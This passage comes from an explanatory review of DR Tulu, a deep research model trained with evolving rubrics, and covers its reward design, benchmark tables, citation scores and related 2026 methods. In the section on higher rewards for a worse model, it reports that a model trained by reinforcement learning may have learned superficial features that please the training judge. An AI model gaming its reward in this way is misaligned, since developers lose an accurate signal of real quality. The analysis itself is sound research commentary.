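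Some rollouts contained Python code instead of a survey. In the team's published example, the program loads a file of survey responses, removes duplicates and looks for similar answers. The model seems to have interpreted "survey" as a questionnaire rather than a literature review. Qwen models are known to answer in code, as Shao had already described in *Spurious Rewards*. The fixed rubric did not discourage this. In the run with evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 wrote negative rubrics against the irrelevant code, which became rarer as training went on.

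The experiment shows how the mechanism works, but it is an easy test because the fixed rubric had only one requirement. A better rubric could have asked for a prose survey from the start. Shao and colleagues would reply, fairly, that nobody expected the code, but anyone who had seen it once could add a fixed rubric against it for every later question.

### How fixed rubrics compare

*Rubrics as Rewards* is a more serious example of training with fixed rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had language models write 7 to 20 rubrics for each question, based on a reference answer. They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered without search. Their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that had no rubrics. The test was HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.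 This suggests that fixed rubrics can make a useful reward, at least for answers that don't require searching.

Their scoring formula is almost the same as DR Tulu's, but they describe faults in positive form, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so the judge model doesn't have to give high scores to bad behaviour. They also tried having the judge model give a single overall score based on the whole list of rubrics, which worked better than adding up separate scores. RLER can't easily do this because it uses each rubric's separate score to decide which rubrics to keep.

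Two of their results support the design of RLER. In the first, models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9% on 1,000 HealthBench questions, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without reference answers and 34.8% for rubrics written by humans. Access to a good answer seems to matter more than whether a person or a model writes the rubric. When a question has no reference answer, RLER's initial search serves as a substitute.

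The other result is that removing all the rubrics about pitfalls made no difference, with a score of 37.2% either way. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard to predict which mistakes a model will make, so pitfalls written in advance are often irrelevant. RLER avoids this problem by writing rubrics about mistakes after the model makes them. Shao and colleagues cite two projects from the same period that also derive rubrics from a model's own answers during training, but neither uses search, so their rubrics can't draw on newly found sources.

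### Closed models inside an open method

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, the ICML 2026 version of the paper, describes DR Tulu as the first "fully open" model trained directly for long-form deep research. The model has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and its latest release, from February 2026, extends training to step 4,000, according to Hugging Face's *DR Tulu 8B*. The team also published the instructions for the rubric writer and the judge model, so outsiders can inspect nearly everything about how the reward works.

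RLER is harder to run without closed models. Anyone can reuse GPT-5's example sessions without paying for GPT-5, because they are a finished dataset, but evolving rubrics respond to the rollouts of the particular model in training. Someone who trains a different model with RLER therefore needs a rubric writer and a judge model at every step. With 256 answers per step and at least five rubrics for most questions, the judge model has to give more than a thousand scores each time. Shao and colleagues found that extra computing power did not speed up training, because outside services limited how many requests they could make.

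Open models could take over these jobs, though switching models would change the reward. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric writers that had no reference answers, and found that rubrics from an open 72-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 32.7% on the HealthBench questions, close to the 34.2% for GPT-4o's rubrics. But the rubric writer's task is harder in RLER, because it has to compare eight search sessions at once, which can run to about 130,000 tokens, and work out what separates the good ones from the bad.

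## How well did the reward design work, and where does it fall short?

Reinforcement learning clearly improved DR Tulu's reports and citations. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from evolving rubrics rather than from the rest of the training.

### Results on four benchmarks

Shao and colleagues tested the model on four benchmarks that require long answers:

- ScholarQA-CS2, the successor to OpenScholar's ScholarQA-CS, with 100 test questions about scientific literature
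- HealthBench, from which they sampled 1,000 clinical conversations
- ResearchQA, with 776 questions and rubrics drawn from survey articles
- DeepResearchBench, with 50 English and 50 Chinese questions on general topics

| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 | – |
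| DR Tulu, final version | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 | $0.0019 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 | $0.032 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 87.7 | 32.0 | 75.0 | 36.1 | 57.7 | $1.30 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 | $0.29 |

The paper gives the average after fine-tuning as 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5. The November 2025 version, after 1,900 steps and about 9,700 GPU-hours, averaged 63.7. (Hugging Face also shows 63.7 for the final version, but that average covers seven benchmarks, three of them with short answers.) The team then continued to 4,000 steps and stopped when performance began to level off. The extra steps nearly tripled the total computation, to about 27,000 GPU-hours over 70 days, and added about two points to the average.

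Although reinforcement learning used only long-form questions, it also raised average accuracy on three sets of short factual questions from 58.0% to 61.3%. Several times during training, the team ran out of credit for web searches and the search tool returned only errors until they topped it up, but the model generally kept improving.

The final version's average is 0.7 points higher than OpenAI Deep Research's, a gap too small to show which is better. To save money, the team ran OpenAI's system on only 100 questions each from HealthBench and ResearchQA, and they took its DeepResearchBench score from that benchmark's creators. Its ScholarQA-CS2 score is 79.6 in the main table, but the four components in the appendix average 76.9. All the closed systems date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how DR Tulu compares with newer ones.

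Matching OpenAI's system also leaves plenty of room for improvement. *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark from November 2025, contains more than 2,500 rubrics written by experts. OpenAI's and Google's deep research systems met less than 68% of them on average, mainly because they missed context implied in the questions or reasoned poorly about what they retrieved.

DR Tulu's clearest advantage is its cost, which is almost a thousand times lower than OpenAI Deep Research's. The comparison favors DR Tulu a little, because its cost is an estimate from the market price of running Qwen3-8B, while OpenAI's is a bill for reports more than three times as long. Tongyi DeepResearch is a fairer comparison because the team estimated its cost the same way, and DR Tulu is about 17 times cheaper.

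### Better citations, and rivals that don't cite

The table shows citation scores on ScholarQA-CS2, with F1 calculated from the precision and recall next to it.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 65.3 | 51.6 | 57.6 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 | 80.5 |
| DR Tulu after 4,000 steps | 90.5 | 71.6 | 79.9 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
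| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8 | 45.6 | 54.5 |

These figures aren't comparable with OpenScholar's, which come from a different test. Among the systems here, only Ai2 ScholarQA cited better than DR Tulu. It is a fixed pipeline that uses Claude Sonnet, a much larger closed model, so training a small model to cite did not quite match a good pipeline with a strong model.

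The closed systems were at some disadvantage. DR Tulu cites the exact passages it retrieved, but OpenAI Deep Research and GPT-5 provide only links, so the team downloaded the text of each linked page and gave it to the judge model. A good citation can fail this check if the page blocks automatic downloads or the relevant sentence is buried in a long document. DR Tulu deserves some credit for citing exact passages, because readers can check them more easily, but the gap in scores probably overstates the difference in accuracy.

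The comparison with open models is more lopsided because none of them cites its sources. They all score zero for citations, which make up half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score. The other half depends on how fully the answer meets the rubrics and how relevant it is. DR Tulu scored 92.4 on the rubrics and 98.8 on relevance, compared with 89.5 and 96.4 for Tongyi DeepResearch.

If we count only those two measures, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi on this benchmark shrinks from 41.8 points to 2.7, and its average lead across all four benchmarks shrinks from 15.6 to 5.8. It makes sense to penalize a research report for lacking sources, but most of the 15.6-point lead in the paper's abstract comes from comparing a model trained to cite with one that was not. The remaining 5.8 points are a respectable lead over a model with 30 billion parameters.

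### How much the rubrics contributed

Small differences between training methods may be noise. In a test of two web browsers, the team apparently reran the final model with the browser used for the main results. Its HealthBench score rose by 1.2 points and its ScholarQA-CS2 score fell by 1.1, though the average barely changed. Search results are one source of variation, since on average only six of the top ten were the same when the team repeated 100 Google queries after a week. The judge model seems more stable, at least on average. When GPT-4.1 scored the same HealthBench answers twice, the results differed by less than 0.2 points.

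Shao and colleagues compared types of rubric by training an earlier fine-tuned version of the model for 500 steps with each type, keeping the rubrics fixed. The "general" rubric called for every answer to be comprehensive, thorough, factual and coherent.

| Rubrics | ScholarQA-CS2 | Average of the other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 48.5 |
| General | 80.6 | 46.2 |
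| Written from memory | 83.2 | 46.3 |
| Written after a search | 82.8 | 48.0 |

Search-based rubrics had the highest average across all four benchmarks, at 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written from memory and 54.8 for the general rubric. But the only consistent improvement was on the benchmark that scores citations. None of the rubric types raised the average of the other three benchmarks.

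The citation reward may well explain this pattern. According to the team's training schedule, it was on throughout these runs, and it rewarded citations, which ScholarQA-CS2 measures and the other benchmarks largely don't. This is an inference, and another possible explanation is that all the training questions in this experiment came from OpenScholar's users, so they resembled those in ScholarQA-CS2 more than HealthBench's clinical conversations.

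In the 2025 version of the paper, adding evolving rubrics to the search-based ones improved the average by 0.9 points after 650 training steps. In the ICML version's longer comparison, over 2,500 steps, the gain grew during training and reached up to 2 points. This fits the idea behind RLER, since rubrics have more chances to adapt in a longer run. However, the gain is a small part of the roughly 11 points that reinforcement learning added, and most of the improvement seems to need only the search-based rubrics and the other rewards.

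The ICML version also tests the citation reward, but only from step 650, when the team split training into one branch that kept the reward and one that dropped it. By step 1,300, the branch without the reward had a slightly higher average, 61.2 compared with 60.6. Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubrics, not the citation reward, drive the gains.

That is plausible for the content of the reports. During the first 1,000 steps, the ScholarQA-CS2 score rose by 13.5 points, while HealthBench, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench rose by 1 to 4 points each. Over the next 3,000 steps, ScholarQA-CS2 gained 2.5 points, HealthBench 10.6, ResearchQA 5.5 and DeepResearchBench 5.3. The citation reward was off for most of those later steps, so it can't account for much of the later progress.

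The test is less convincing for citations. Both branches had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the test can't show what would have happened without that reward from the start. The team also switched the reward back on at step 3,350 because the model's citations had got worse, so rubrics alone apparently did not keep them accurate.

Another experiment tested whether RLER depends on closed models by using Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, as both rubric writer and judge. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini in those roles. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that RLER does not need a stronger model.

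But here too, nearly all the progress was on ScholarQA-CS2. On the other three benchmarks, the run with Qwen3-8B gained an average of 0.8 points over the fine-tuned model, and the run with the GPT models gained 2.3. Qwen3-8B's context window was also too small for the full search sessions, so it received only the final answers and its evolving rubrics could not draw directly on the retrieved passages. A weak judge may be good enough to teach citation but not to improve much else.

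### A higher reward for a worse model

Shao and colleagues found that the model with the highest training reward was not the best one. Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning alone earned more reward than the model that was fine-tuned first, but did far worse on the benchmarks. Even a model fine-tuned on only 5% of the examples outperformed it after reinforcement learning. The model without fine-tuning also made many more tool calls, which may not have helped. In a separate test, DR Tulu's performance usually levelled off once it was allowed about five calls.

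The training rewards and the benchmarks may favour different things. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in training, but the benchmarks use other judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their own rubrics, some of them written by experts. The model may have learned to do things that raise its scores from GPT-4.1-mini but not from the other judges.

The quality of the starting model may matter too. If all eight answers to a question are poor, the judge may score one higher for a superficial feature, which GRPO then reinforces. Evolving rubrics don't necessarily prevent this, because the software keeps the rubrics whose scores differ most between answers, whether or not the difference matters. The team did not test these explanations. The totals are not strictly comparable either, since each run develops its own evolving rubrics.

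Within a single run, higher rewards usually went with better benchmark results. The reward can therefore help monitor training, but it is a poor guide for choosing a starting model. The team saw a similar problem when they fine-tuned DR Tulu further on its own best answers. The model improved at first, but after reinforcement learning it did worse on HealthBench and ScholarQA-CS2 than the version without the extra fine-tuning.

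Shao's earlier paper *Spurious Rewards* found that some Qwen models get better at mathematics even when the rewards have nothing to do with correct answers. DR Tulu is also built on a Qwen model, so an improvement after training does not prove that it learned anything from the rubrics. The team therefore trained another version with random rewards, and the versions trained with search-based and evolving rubrics both outperformed it. This makes it unlikely that just any reward would have worked. The comparison doesn't rule out that the model learned one judge's preferences, because random rewards don't reflect any judge's preferences.

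### A test on gene variants

GeneticDiseasesQA tests DR Tulu in a field it was not specifically trained for. Its 47 questions cover 24 disease-causing gene variants and ask, for instance, whether a variant makes a protein stop working or gives it a harmful new effect. Doctors need such details to judge whether a patient might benefit from a treatment that targets the gene. The correct answers come from published assessments, each agreed on by two members of an expert working group. The DR Tulu team blocked the publication containing these assessments in its own search tools and found no citations of it in the closed systems' answers.

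GPT-4.1 judged whether a report contained the expected facts, whether the sources supported its claims, whether it cited the kind of evidence requested, and whether it related sources to each other. DR Tulu did better than Qwen3-8B with search on all four measures, and found more of the expected facts than Ai2 ScholarQA. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found more of those facts than DR Tulu, but DR Tulu was competitive with them on the other three measures.

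Those three measures are fairly easy to satisfy. The last requires only one statement about how two sources relate. The judge that compares claims with web pages, apparently the one used here, is also instructed to accept a source when only its title is available, if the title suggests that the paper is relevant.

One published example concerns a variant of CACNA1A, a gene for a calcium channel in nerve cells. DR Tulu concluded that the variant most likely makes the channel harmful rather than inactive, and sensibly noted that it had found no direct measurements. But it supported the claim that such variants need more laboratory tests by citing a page called "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6". Judging by its title, the page is a list of variants, so it is an odd source for a recommendation about experiments.

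### Evolving rubrics in 2026

Several groups have since tried to generate rubrics without a separate closed model. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a single model learns to write both the answers and new criteria for judging them. On medical questions, it outperformed a version in which GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, as in DR Tulu, by 2.88 points on HealthBench and 0.83 on LLMEval-Med. Neither version had DR Tulu's search and citation training, so the comparison covers only how the rubrics were generated.

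*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the case for search-based rubrics. It treats writing a rubric as a research task that requires its own search for evidence. Models with about 8 billion parameters were competitive on six benchmarks after training on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples, compared with about 9,000 questions for DR Tulu. When the model wrote its own rubrics, it did at least as well as with the benchmarks' rubrics, but training became unstable if this went on for too long.

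Better rubrics can also require more calls to an outside model. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a different project from *EvoRubric*, develops rubrics and answers in competition with each other. With 32 rollouts per step, it needs about 80 calls, compared with 32 for fixed rubrics written by experts.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) addresses the weakness in how RLER selects rubrics. It compares rubrics using pairs of artificial answers and discourages unnecessary criteria. The resulting rubrics improved later training. But the method still relies on a language model to compare answers, and that model can misjudge work it can't verify, such as complex code.

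Rubrics can also improve answers without further training. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of deep research agents into 13 types and uses these to write rubrics. A verifier checks each answer against the rubrics and sends feedback to the agent, which tries again. With strong closed models, this raised accuracy by 8–11% on difficult parts of the GAIA and XBench-DeepResearch benchmarks. Unlike RLER, this method requires extra computation for every question a user asks, which would erode DR Tulu's main advantage, its low cost.
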